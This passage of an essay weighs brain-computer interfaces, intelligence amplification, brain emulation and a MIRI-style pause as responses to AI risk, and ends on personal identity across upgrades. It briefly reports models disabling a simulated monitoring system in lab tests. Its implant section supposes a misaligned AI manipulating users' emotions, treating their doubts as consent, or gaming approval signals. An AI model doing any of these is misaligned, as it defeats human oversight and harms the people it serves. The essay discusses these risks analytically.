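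Altman is also pursuing the strict kind. In January 2026 he and five others launched Merge Labs, which plans to build brain-computer interfaces for the general public. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says he is a co-founder "in a personal capacity", although OpenAI, which he runs, is an investor. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the company raised $252 million in its first round of funding. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* gives a reported valuation of about $850 million. Among American companies in the field, only Neuralink had raised more.

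The scientists at Merge Labs want to use ultrasound instead of pushing electrodes into brain tissue. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and show details about a tenth of a millimetre across. Researchers already use it to follow blood flow, which increases where neurons are active, but with a delay of a second or more. Merge hopes to get a better signal by putting proteins into neurons that would let ultrasound detect each cell's activity. The company hasn't said how it would get the proteins there. Core Memory's reporter presumes that it would use gene therapy, and points out that no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, a co-founder, says the work "will probably take many years". The first trials will be medical, and in October 2026 Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* reported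 that Merge had still not said publicly what it would use the device for.

### Whether joining would end the conflict

Altman argues that two species that want the same thing will come into conflict, and that we should instead become one team whose members care about each other. But humans are already one species and have fought each other throughout their history, and a tyrant with a brain implant would still be a tyrant. Caring about each other would keep a merged population safe, but nobody has explained how an implant would make people care.

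Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the Merge*, pointed out that Altman also assumes the machines will want to bring us with them. The gorillas in Musk's comparison could not have escaped the zoo by deciding to merge with humans, because humans had no reason to agree. Unlike the gorillas, people are building the other party and can try to give it a reason to agree, but that means trying to align it.

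AI may not become a rival that people need to join. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces the drive for dominance to natural selection, which made animals compete for scarce resources. People select AI systems for being useful, so he expects these systems to be submissive, and worries more that they will flatter their users. This is a good objection to treating AI as a species with evolved instincts, but a weaker one to the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on instincts. Heylighen replies that no real system could work out the best means to a single fixed goal, because the possibilities multiply too fast. But a system can find a harmful plan without finding the best one. In laboratory tests, some models disabled a simulated monitoring system even though they had no evolved drive to dominate.

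People don't need to merge with AI to be safe from it if Heylighen is right, and if he is wrong, they would be merging with something that may seek power for ends they don't share.

### Why the brain would hold the machine back

*We have to Upgrade*, a March 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for merging without appealing to rival species. It claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, is inevitable. It argues that present humans would soon lose control of AGI and that any alignment would probably be unstable. Even if people did keep control, it adds, awful people would have far more power to do awful things. It concludes that the only good future for humans is one in which they become superintelligent themselves, and that brain-computer interfaces look like the way to begin.

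Carl Shulman, who wrote the paper on embryo selection with Bostrom, replied about two days after the post appeared, in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (Shulman, 2023). He agreed that enhancement could help with alignment if many people had it before AGI arrived, but he thought the available enhancements would not let anyone keep up with AGI for more than "a few weeks or months". He expected AI research to keep improving the machine half of the partnership while the brain stayed much the same, so the human-AI cyborgs would become "basically AI systems". He thought a faster connection would not remove the bottleneck, which was the speed of human thought.

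A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose a job takes a person one day on her own. A share h of the work must pass through her brain, and a machine does the rest s times faster than she could. The job now takes h + (1 − h)/s days, so their speed together, compared with hers alone, is

total speed = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work passes through her brain and the machine is 100 times faster than she is, together they work 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9, times as fast as she would alone. The machine would be idle for 92 per cent of that time. Even an infinitely fast machine could not make them more than 10 times as fast, because her share would still take a tenth of the original time.

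| Share of work through the brain | Total speed if the machine is 100 times faster | Total speed if it is 10,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One tenth | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| One hundredth | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| One thousandth | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| None | 100 | 10,000 | None |

A rival AI with no human in it would run at the speeds in the bottom row. To reach even half its speed, a merged person could do at most 1/(s − 1) of the work with her brain, or about 1 per cent against a machine 100 times faster and 0.01 per cent against one 10,000 times faster. Her share has to shrink about as fast as the machine improves. Kurzweil's forecast has a similar implication, since if someone's intelligence grew a millionfold while her brain stayed the same, the brain would supply about a millionth of the total. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*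 objects that Altman's good outcome would also mean the disappearance of humanity. On these figures, a merge that kept pace with AI would come close to that even if everyone's body survived.

A better interface would help somewhat. Suppose half of her tenth goes on thinking and half on typing, reading and other communication. A perfect interface would eliminate the second half and raise the total from about 9 to about 17. That would be a large gain in an office, but a small one in a race with something that runs at 100. The work would probably divide as it does in Neuralink's latest prototype. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) describes a participant who can no longer move or speak thinking the words "Hey, Neuralink", followed by a task. Grok, an AI agent from another of Musk's companies, then takes control of the computer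 and carries out the task. This could give the participant a great deal of independence, but Grok works outside the brain, just as it would for someone who gave the instruction aloud.

A defender of merging might answer that the human share can be small and still be the important one, since a chief executive directs her company while making a tiny fraction of its decisions. But she can do so only because most of her staff tell her the truth and try to do what she asks. The machine part of a merged person would have to be equally trustworthy, so someone would have to align it first. The merged person could also let the machine part act unchecked and correct it afterwards, which would be faster overall, but by then it might have done something nobody could undo.

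Uploading is the only form of merging that avoids the bottleneck, because it also speeds up the human's share of the work. If an emulated brain and a machine each ran 100 times faster than a biological brain, together they would work 100 times faster however they divided the work. Whether the original person would survive the procedure is a separate question. The technology doesn't exist yet. Shulman thinks that advanced AGI could quickly develop it, in which case uploading would arrive only after the machines that people had hoped to keep up with.

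### The pace of AI and the pace of trials

METR, an American research organisation, measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimates rise more than 250-fold, from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to at least sixteen hours for a version of Claude Mythos Preview assessed three years later. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, though METR later reduced some recent values by up to a fifth. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above sixteen hours.

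Brain implants have improved much more slowly. If the tests are comparable, the best cursor speed has doubled about once every five and a half years since 2017. In five and a half years, time horizons would grow more than a thousandfold even at METR's slower rate. Cursor speed and time horizons measure different things, and neither measures intelligence. Moving a cursor twice as fast doesn't let a person do tasks that are twice as long, so the comparison probably understates how far implants lag behind AI.

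The number of Neuralink patients has doubled about every seven months since the first operation. But each new patient gets roughly what the previous one got, and Infobae reports that only about a hundred people worldwide have received an implant in a trial. Some of the work also can't be hurried. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man who used a speech implant independently every day for two years. This is an excellent result for him, but the researchers had to wait the full two years to learn that the implant would last that long. An AI company, by contrast, can run thousands of tests at once and install the improved model everywhere the same afternoon.

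These rates also allow a rough check of Shulman's estimate of "weeks or months". Suppose an upgrade let people handle tasks k times longer than before. If AI's time horizon doubles every D days, AI would catch up in D × log₂(k) days. The advantage from a fourfold improvement would last about six months at METR's faster rate and thirteen at its slower one. A tenfold improvement, far beyond what any trial has produced, would keep people ahead for between ten and twenty-one months. Shulman assumed that AGI would speed up AI research, which would shorten all these periods. Without that assumption his estimate looks slightly too pessimistic, but an advantage that disappears in a year or two is still a weak basis for permanent safety.

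*We have to Upgrade* concedes that people are losing this race. It estimates, with wide margins of error, that upgrading will take about fifteen years and that humans have about six years of control left. One commenter saw essentially no chance that upgrading would take only fifteen years. Adapting a prototype and testing it on humans could take that long, the commenter wrote, even if the prototype already made chimpanzees much cleverer reliably, and no such prototype exists. Another commenter began a doctorate in neuroscience hoping to enhance human intelligence, but left to work on AI safety after deciding that AI would come first. This commenter now thinks delaying the loss of control is easier than speeding up the research on upgrades.

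### Giving an AI access to the brain

Merging could also make a misaligned AI more dangerous. Shulman thought that if you don't trust an AI, you shouldn't let it read from your brain and write to it. A device that only reads could reveal what frightens or tempts you before you said anything. A device that also writes could change how you feel about the AI, and you might then use your altered judgement to decide whether anything was wrong. An implant that made you want to keep it would be harder to give up than a manipulative chatbot.

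Musk evidently takes this sort of danger seriously. Shaikh reports in *Elon Musk Wants Neuralink to Tackle Neck and Back Pain* that in November 2026 he predicted "Super intelligence will hack your limbic system", the parts of the brain that deal with emotion and memory. Musk may believe this will happen with or without implants. People can certainly be manipulated through their eyes and ears, and a superintelligence might need nothing more, but that is hardly a reason to give it a more direct route through an implant.

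The best reply is that closer links could help people to align AI in the first place. Musk argues that faster communication would let us tell machines more about what we want. Shulman answers that an AGI trying to help would understand speech very well, so the connection would add little. Much of today's AI training supports his view. Someone comparing two AI-written reports might spend twenty minutes reading them and one second clicking on the better one. An implant could save her the click, but she would still need to read the reports to decide.

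A more promising idea is that brain signals might reveal things people can't easily put into words. The brain produces a recognisable electrical response when someone notices a mistake, and a device might detect a person's unease about a plan before they could explain it. Developers could use such signals to train an AI or to make it stop. But immediate reactions can differ from considered values, as when people flinch at vaccinations or enjoy flattery. Feedback from human evaluators has made AI systems more convincing but no more correct, and a system trained to produce a feeling of approval might similarly learn to produce it even when its work didn't merit approval. If the implant could also stimulate the brain, the system could create that feeling directly.

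Another difficulty with relying on the link for oversight is that OpenAI expects high-bandwidth interfaces to use AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". The noisier the signal, the more the AI has to guess, and a misaligned AI could guess in its own favour. If a woman had second thoughts about a plan, the software might treat them as consent. Engineers could reduce this risk by keeping the decoder simple and separate from the AI under supervision, but then the person and the AI would not be merged.

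Shulman himself makes a more modest suggestion, that American and Chinese leaders might use brain-reading devices to verify that each was telling the truth about a treaty on AGI. No existing device could do this reliably, and it is hard to imagine a head of state agreeing to it. But the device would only have to read brains, and it could help the two governments trust each other enough to slow down.

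## Making people smarter before building superintelligence

Shulman thought enhancement could help with alignment if many people had it before AGI arrived. Some AI safety researchers want to stop AI development long enough for that to happen. Governments would halt work on superintelligence, biologists would raise human intelligence well above its present range, and the enhanced people would solve alignment. Supporters call the second step human intelligence amplification. Yudkowsky still wants smarter people, as he did in 1996, but now he wants them to make superintelligence safe. He also wants the race to build it, which he once encouraged, to stop until they have done so.

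### What the smarter people would be for

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains what amplification could add. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is possible, but that present researchers are nowhere near a solution and are too easily convinced that they have one. AI companies hope to use AI to solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve what the best human researchers can't would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Humans, by contrast, come "pre-aligned", they say, because even the cleverest have the same basic social motives as everyone else.

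Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they were about to turn lead into gold. But Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, and the two writers hope that people one or two steps beyond him would go further. Such people might notice when they were rationalizing and stop expecting success from clever ideas that don't work.

The history of alchemy doesn't obviously support this hope. Isaac Newton was an alchemist who wrote about a million words on the subject, yet later chemists of much more ordinary ability surpassed him because they had better methods and could learn from one another's experiments. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Great intelligence evidently doesn't guarantee that someone can tell a promising idea from a dead end, and Yudkowsky and Soares give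 no evidence that a little more of it would. Their other claim, that alignment may be too hard for anyone now alive, is more plausible. In that case, greater ability could be necessary even if it wasn't sufficient.

They insist that the halt has to come first. They write that amplification is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". They also say that people who dislike amplification can still join them in shutting down frontier AI development.

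*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty for the halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The coalition would also ban research that made general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says this would give the world "breathing room", partly for research into the safe design of superhuman minds.

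The treaty could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it, which include years of successes in alignment research and a consensus that the field's methods work. Making humans smarter is not one of the conditions. A commenter on *New report*, the treaty's announcement on LessWrong, complained that the treaty had no good exit plan, and was sympathetic to a pause that lasted until uploads or amplified humans were available. Amplification would give the pause a goal, but the length of the pause would then depend on human biology.

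### Benson-Tilsen's case

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on alignment before deciding that humanity needed more brainpower to solve it. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, a November 2025 blog post, he explains why he expects human intelligence amplification to reduce existential risk from AI. He candidly gives Yudkowsky's recommendation as his first reason, but this adds nothing to Yudkowsky's own reasons.

His second reason is the reversal test applied to existential risk. He says that making people less intelligent wouldn't make them safer, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so raising it would probably help. He admits that this isn't a proof. The first step is the weak point, because a less intelligent humanity might take another century to build AGI or never manage it, so for this one risk, less intelligence might well be safer. Someone who thinks so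 needn't want to lower anyone's intelligence, because we would also lose medicine and music. Bostrom and Ord use the test to judge whether a change would be good or bad overall, so an opponent can consistently say that more intelligence would be good in most ways but would make this particular danger worse.

Benson-Tilsen also expects smarter people to bring abundance, which would weaken the motive for building AGI. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, companies could no longer justify a gamble on AGI by promising the same cures. This might persuade voters, but it would do less to sway people who build AI for money or status, and in a later essay he concedes that the effect is presumably not very large. He adds that societies have become kinder and less violent as they grew richer over the centuries, and might therefore watch AI more carefully, but that growth also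 produced nuclear weapons and AI companies.

He has a better argument about ideas. Good outcomes are narrower targets than bad ones, so reaching them takes more understanding. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. It's easier to make nuclear fuel melt down than to get useful power from it. The difference is even greater for AGI. Someone who only wants to build it can try repeatedly and learn from each machine that doesn't work, while someone who wants it to be safe may have only one attempt and would have to rely on foresight instead. Benson-Tilsen concludes that extra brainpower helps good projects more than bad ones.

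The premise seems right, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose that AGI needs C more ideas, which researchers produce at a rate of c a year, and that alignment needs A more ideas, which arrive at a rate of a. Alignment comes first only if

A/a < C/c

If alignment would take fifty years and AGI twenty, doubling everyone's output cuts these to twenty-five and ten. AGI still comes first, and people have ten fewer years to prepare. Alignment's need for more ideas is a reason to expect it to finish after AGI arrives, and speeding up all research equally doesn't change that order. Amplification helps only if it speeds up alignment research by a larger factor than capabilities research, or if something else, such as a treaty, holds capabilities research back. It could favor alignment in this way if present humans can't produce the necessary ideas at all, however long they work. Yudkowsky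 and Soares suspect something close to this, and it is the best reason to want people more capable than any now alive.

Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter AI researchers would see the danger sooner and stop. Someone who understands exponential growth notices a pandemic after the first thousand cases, and he thinks such a person would also see that nobody could monitor or shut down a self-improving AI. He assumes he is right about the size of the danger. And the people who run AI companies are already clever. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong", and observe that developers who worry about catastrophe face a collective action problem in which they continue because they expect others to build the technology anyway. A smarter chief executive with the same rivals would have much the same incentive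 to continue.

### Why they might make things worse

In part 1, Benson-Tilsen doubted the sincerity of people who say that amplification would increase the risk. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, published by early March 2026, he gives more than a dozen reasons why it might. He doesn't believe many of them, but some give him "real pause". He considers gains of 30 or 50 IQ points and assumes that anyone could have them, because restricting access to people of good character would be impractical and unfair.

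He distinguishes between "Red" AI research, which scales up proven ideas in large data centres, and "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Regulators can find a data centre by its chips and electricity use, but they would struggle even to define Blue research, which needs only ordinary computers and conversation. Blue research also depends most on very difficult ideas, so it has the most to gain from very clever people. Persuading the public and negotiating treaties depend more on patience and legwork, which amplification would speed up much less. Amplified people could therefore strengthen the research that a pause is worst at controlling.

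Adding talented people may also help alignment research less than capabilities research. Someone working on capabilities can try an idea, see whether the model improves and combine the idea with other people's. In alignment, many problems may not appear until the dangerous machine exists, and progress often means ruling out approaches, which is hard to divide among a large team. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment gains most from a few extraordinarily clever people, while capabilities research can also use many who are fairly clever.

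Present technology would mostly supply the second kind. Suppose embryo selection raised the average IQ of a million children by three points without changing the spread. Three points is roughly what the corrected estimates for ten embryos suggest.

| Children out of a million with | No selection | Average three points higher |
|---|---|---|
| IQ above 130 | 23,000 | 36,000 |
| IQ above 160 | 32 | 72 |

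More than twice as many people would score above 160, which might help alignment. But there would also be 13,000 more people above 130, clever enough to do useful work at an AI company, and nobody would be smarter than the smartest people already alive. If Benson-Tilsen is right about who helps which field, weak amplification could be worse than none, and the plan needs strong methods that don't yet exist.

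The doubt about wisdom is harder to quantify. Benson-Tilsen compares amplified people to a three-year-old with an adult's strength, who would be dangerous unless she also had an adult's self-control. Researchers can only select for what they can measure, and IQ is easy to measure, so amplification might increase intelligence without increasing wisdom. His answer in part 1 was that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult mental tasks, which brainpower should make easier. This is partly true, since a person who can follow a long chain of consequences is better able to avoid bad ones. But that person also has to want to follow the chain when the conclusion is inconvenient, and the young Yudkowsky didn't when he was eager to build AI.

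Benson-Tilsen also argues from numbers that if one amplified person in a thousand were exceptionally wise, a million amplified people would include a thousand who were both wise and brilliant. But the other 999,000 would be amplified too, and an unwise minority could do a great deal of harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people may reasonably fear a power grab, but think the problem is manageable if the people being enhanced start out "visibly altruistic", gain intelligence slowly and work in well-designed institutions. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to researchers and funders on the book's website, adds that humans have some chance of telling who is really kind. But genetic selection of embryos happens before anyone knows what sort of person it will produce. A method that worked on adults would let people choose volunteers of known character, but no such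 method exists. The children might also grow up with no wish to work on alignment, even if their parents chose their genes for that purpose.

### How long the pause would have to last

A child conceived in the spring of 2027 would be born around the end of that year and turn 22 in late 2049, so she could start research in about 2050. Much of that delay is unavoidable. A commenter on *New cause area*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about amplification, allows at least 20 to 25 years between birth and active research. She also might not do her best work straight away. Einstein finished general relativity at 36, an age she would reach in late 2063.

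The pause has to last long enough for scientists to develop the method, for the children to grow up and then for them to do their research. A commenter on part 2 guesses that with perhaps $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could have strong genetic methods within five or ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many amplified researchers might need "years or decades" to solve alignment, and the table uses ten years for this.

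| Year of conception | Method | Research begins | Alignment solved | Pause, if it starts in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Present embryo selection | 2050 | 2060 | 33 years |
| 2032 | Strong methods, after five years' development | 2055 | 2065 | 38 years |
| 2037 | Strong methods, after ten years' development | 2060 | 2070 | 43 years |

Present selection is too weak for the first row to matter much, so the plan needs a pause of about 40 years, or 50 if the research takes 20. Another commenter thinks a lightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before parents could responsibly go further. That would put strong amplification about 50 years away and require a pause of about 60.

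AI forecasts suggest there is much less time. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Even the latest date is seventeen years before the child of 2027 could start work. In *The Problem*, MIRI says it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. These forecasts may be wrong, but without a pause, the plan would work only if they were wrong by decades.

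Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this. In a 2026 *FAQ* on timing, he writes that genetic methods are "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within fifteen years. But he doubts anyone should be confident that it will, because he thinks AI has acquired most of its abilities by copying human work and may still lack ideas it would need to think for itself. That could explain the progress so far, but it leaves open how many ideas are missing and how long researchers will take to find them.

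He also argues that amplification is worth pursuing even if AGI probably comes first. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 5 per cent in each year that it hasn't already arrived. If some solution would make the world safe in fifty years, bringing it forward to forty reduces the risk by the chance that AGI would have come in between:

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

At 10 per cent a year the benefit is still about 1 per cent, which would do a great deal of good if the danger is extinction. However, the calculation assumes that amplification would end the danger. In the same model, much also depends on the pause. With a 5 per cent annual risk, the chance of getting through the 43 years in the last row of the table is 11 per cent, and with a 10 per cent risk it is 1 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, governments would have to hold the annual risk to about 1 in 400.

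That is a lot to expect of a treaty that either superpower could leave with twelve months' notice. Its limits on computing would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, a program that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 2 × 10¹⁹, which one gaming computer could do in a few days. They therefore want to restrict research as well as computing, though they call such bans "normally a bad idea". The people best able to come up with a dangerous new idea would be the amplified researchers, who would reach adulthood several decades into the pause, when a single such idea could do the most damage.

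A method that worked on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it could also take decades to develop. Geneticists can learn from the variation among billions of living people, whereas someone testing a brain treatment might wait a year for one result. Adult brains have also lost much of their flexibility, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver anything to them. He would probably switch to adult methods if a government gave those methods resources on something like the scale of the Manhattan Project.

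### Copying researchers instead

Emulation would avoid childhood. Researchers could copy an adult whose character people already knew, make many copies and run them fast. At a hundred times normal speed, a team would get through twenty years of work in about ten weeks. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap adds that emulation has a clear goal and that scientists can see roughly how far they are from it, which is much harder to say of AI. They also might not need to understand how the mind works, as long as they could copy its parts accurately enough.

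In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered whether brain emulation was worth promoting as a safer route than AI. We would probably understand the abilities of emulations better than those of a new kind of machine. Emulations might also keep human motives, and the transition might be slower. But he saw two large problems. The world would face new risks from the transition to emulations, and would still have to go through a second transition, from emulations to AI. And a push for emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. He thought this might be an especially unsafe kind of AI, and he did not clearly endorse emulation.

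Neuromorphic AI could easily come before scientists can copy a person's brain. A copy has to get billions of neurons right, but scientists may need to understand only one of the brain's tricks to improve an AI, such as how a child learns a new word from a few examples.

This worry probably matters less than it did in 2014, as long as AI companies are making rapid progress without copying the brain closely. It would matter more during a pause. The treaty limits computing, and the brain learns from far less data than today's AI, so its methods might let someone build powerful AI within the limits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would fail if a new approach needed much less computing.

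The treaty would affect emulations too. An H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simply modelled neurons implies that one emulation running at normal speed would need roughly a thousand such chips, more than sixty times the number the treaty allows outside monitored buildings. Running it a hundred times faster would take a hundred thousand. Emulations would therefore have to run in monitored buildings, where inspectors could watch the emulated researchers closely. That makes them safer than human researchers in that respect, but somebody would have the power to copy them or switch them off. Benson-Tilsen believes emulation would work but take longer than genetic methods, and he calls it "very dangerous".

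### Helm-Burger's mixed plan

Nathan Helm-Burger, who has helped develop tests of whether AI could assist with biological weapons, doesn't believe a pause can last for decades. In *A Path to Human Autonomy* (2024), he argues that stopping large training runs would send talented engineers back to looking for better algorithms, so the first run after the pause might produce a vastly more capable AI. Banning all AI research, he argues, would mean monitoring every personal computer. He would rather the government take over the leading companies and make their researchers work under tight security, which he thinks might delay AGI by "a couple of years, maybe even three".

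His plan uses that time to pursue several kinds of upgrade at once. Developers would first keep AI as an obedient tool and use it to speed up gene editing and brain implants, and to police dangerous research elsewhere. Meanwhile, laboratories would study digital people, including emulations. Helm-Burger rejects merging with AI because it implies a compromise over human values. He wants digital people who keep fully human values and can improve themselves fast enough to stay ahead of any rogue AI. He would not make the early ones work, since that would be slavery. Upgrading would be voluntary, with limits on how fast anyone could change, and a "brave and trustworthy few" would go furthest.

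He is more realistic than Yudkowsky and Soares about how long governments might hold back AI, but his dates are hard to reconcile. He wants society to be ready for AI that can begin improving itself within five years, by about 2029, and a three-year delay would move that to 2032. He expects the first complete scan of a human brain's synapses in the mid-2030s and a working emulation perhaps two years later. Even that seems optimistic, because going from the cubic millimetre of mouse brain that scientists had mapped by 2025 to a whole human brain by 2035 would mean doubling the volume every six months, and a map alone would not be enough to run an emulation.

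Obedient AI would have to keep the world safe during the years in between. An AI powerful enough to police everybody else's research could also make whoever controlled it a dictator. Keeping it obedient would also mean solving much of the problem that the smarter people were supposed to solve. Helm-Burger sees the danger of dictatorship. He would not trust the American president with such a machine, and after jokingly suggesting Switzerland, he decides he wouldn't trust the Swiss government either.

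## Does the same person survive the upgrades?

Even if every procedure in Helm-Burger's plan left the volunteers healthy, those who went furthest would gain nothing if the resulting being was someone else. Premise 3 of the stepwise argument assumes that the person survives each upgrade. Surviving here means remaining the same person, which is different from remaining similar. Identical twins are alike but are two people, and a woman of eighty is the same person as the girl she once was, despite being very different. Schneider (2008) argues in *Future Minds* that a person needs to know what makes her who she is before she upgrades. If the upgrade removed that, someone else would enjoy the sharper mind and fitter body, and knowingly choosing it would amount to suicide.

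### What has to continue

John Locke argued in 1694 that a person's survival depends on consciousness of the past. If a prince's mind, with all its memories, woke up in a cobbler's body, Locke thought that person would be the prince. Modern versions add intentions, beliefs and character to memory, and require each stage of a person's mental life to help cause the next. Philosophers call this psychological continuity, and most transhumanists rely on it. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past the rocks in a stream. According to the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom wrote and Schneider quotes, it is widely accepted that you survive if you keep things like your memories, values and emotional dispositions, and your earlier stages help determine your later ones.

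The main rival is animalism, the view that each of us is a living human organism and survives as long as it stays alive. Olson defends this view in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* by pointing out that when you look in a mirror, you see an animal that is exactly your size and behaves just as you do. This animal has a working brain and apparently thinks, so if you were something else, there would be two thinkers in your chair. But if surgeons moved your cerebrum, the part of the brain that does most of the thinking, into another body, the person who woke up would remember your life and feel sure of being you. Animalists have to accept the awkward conclusion that this person is someone else, and that you are the organism left without a cerebrum.

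Some philosophers think that you go wherever your brain goes, which gives a more natural answer about the transplant. Others think that you go wherever your stream of consciousness goes. If survival required an unbroken stream, patients would die under general anaesthesia and someone else would wake up, so defenders of this view usually require only that the capacity for consciousness continues.

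| What has to continue | Slow upgrade to a living brain | Sudden, drastic change to a living brain | Scan and upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Survives | Survives only if enough memory and character carry over | Survives, if the upload is conscious and there is only one |
| The living animal | Survives | Survives | Stays behind or dies |
| The brain | Survives | Survives | Stays behind or dies |
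| Consciousness | Survives | Survives if the capacity for it lasts | Unclear |

On all four accounts, a person could survive the slow upgrades that gene therapy or implants might bring, but the accounts disagree about sudden ones. Suppose a treatment replaced a woman's entire memory and personality overnight. On Olson's view she would survive, because she would still be the same animal, but on the psychological view she would be dead. People who fear that a sudden upgrade would kill them are therefore relying on the psychological view, as are people who hope to survive as software.

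In PhilPeople's 2020 survey of philosophers, *Survey Results*, 44 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 19 per cent a biological view, and 15 per cent the view that survival is some further fact. But only 27 per cent thought that a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation, while 54 per cent thought that the person would die. Some who hold a psychological view presumably doubt that an emulation would be conscious. So the theory in the *FAQ* is the most popular, but most philosophers reject the conclusion that transhumanists want to draw from it.

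### Connectedness and continuity

In 1785 Thomas Reid imagined a general who had been flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard and had captured an enemy flag as a young officer. The officer remembered the flogging. The general remembered capturing the flag but had forgotten the flogging. If remembering someone's experiences makes you that person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Schneider uses Reid's story against patternism, Kurzweil's name for his own view, which she considers typical of transhumanists. She says patternism as it stands isn't really a theory of identity.

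Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the usual repair to the memory theory. Psychological connectedness means direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still holding a belief. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when there are at least half as many links as normally hold from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. The general has lost his direct memory of the flogging, but he is strongly connected to himself yesterday, who was strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on back to the boy. Reid's story therefore refutes a theory based on direct memory but not one based on continuity.

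A series of upgrades could keep this chain unbroken while removing almost everything the person started with. Suppose each upgrade preserves 90 per cent of the remaining direct connections. Every upgrade then leaves her strongly connected to the person she was just before it. But after n upgrades, only 0.9ⁿ of her original connections remain, which is less than half after 7 upgrades and less than 1 per cent after 44.

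| Connections kept at each step | Steps until under half remain | Steps until under 1 per cent remain |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 7 | 44 |
| 95 per cent | 14 | 90 |
| 99 per cent | 69 | 459 |
| 99.9 per cent | 693 | 4,603 |

The steps could equally be years. A woman who stopped ageing, took no other upgrade and kept 99 per cent of her connections each year would lose more than half of them in 69 years. A very long life therefore reduces connectedness by itself, and a better memory might be the best protection. The calculation assumes that every connection is equally likely to be lost. If a few of the deepest ones, such as her love for her sister, never faded, connectedness would level off above zero.

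Parfit thought that a person should care about both psychological continuity and connectedness. An unbroken chain of connections isn't enough, because most of us would regret losing all our memories or ceasing to care about what we now love, however smoothly it happened. Connectedness weakens with time, so if it is one of a person's two reasons for special concern about her future, she can rationally care less about her distant future than about next year. In the earlier paper "Personal Identity" (1971), Parfit imagined people with everlasting bodies whose direct psychological connections spanned only part of their lives. He suggested that they might use "I" only for the part to which they were closely connected, and speak of the rest as past and future selves.

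This weakens the stepwise argument even if premise 3 is true. Suppose, more strictly than Parfit did, that a person's concern for her future self should be exactly proportional to connectedness. Each upgrade would then have to make her life at least 11 per cent better (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11) for the later stages to be worth as much to her today as the earlier ones. After 44 upgrades, her life would have to be about 100 times as good as it is now to matter as much to her. But she would also lose connections without upgrading, though more slowly, and if the alternative is death, a future self with 1 per cent of her connections may still be worth something to her.

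### Replacing a brain one part at a time

In *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", David Chalmers (2014) argues that a person could probably survive becoming software if it happened gradually. In his procedure, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes its place, perhaps sending the processing to a computer by radio. The devices replace one neuron after another until none of the originals is left.

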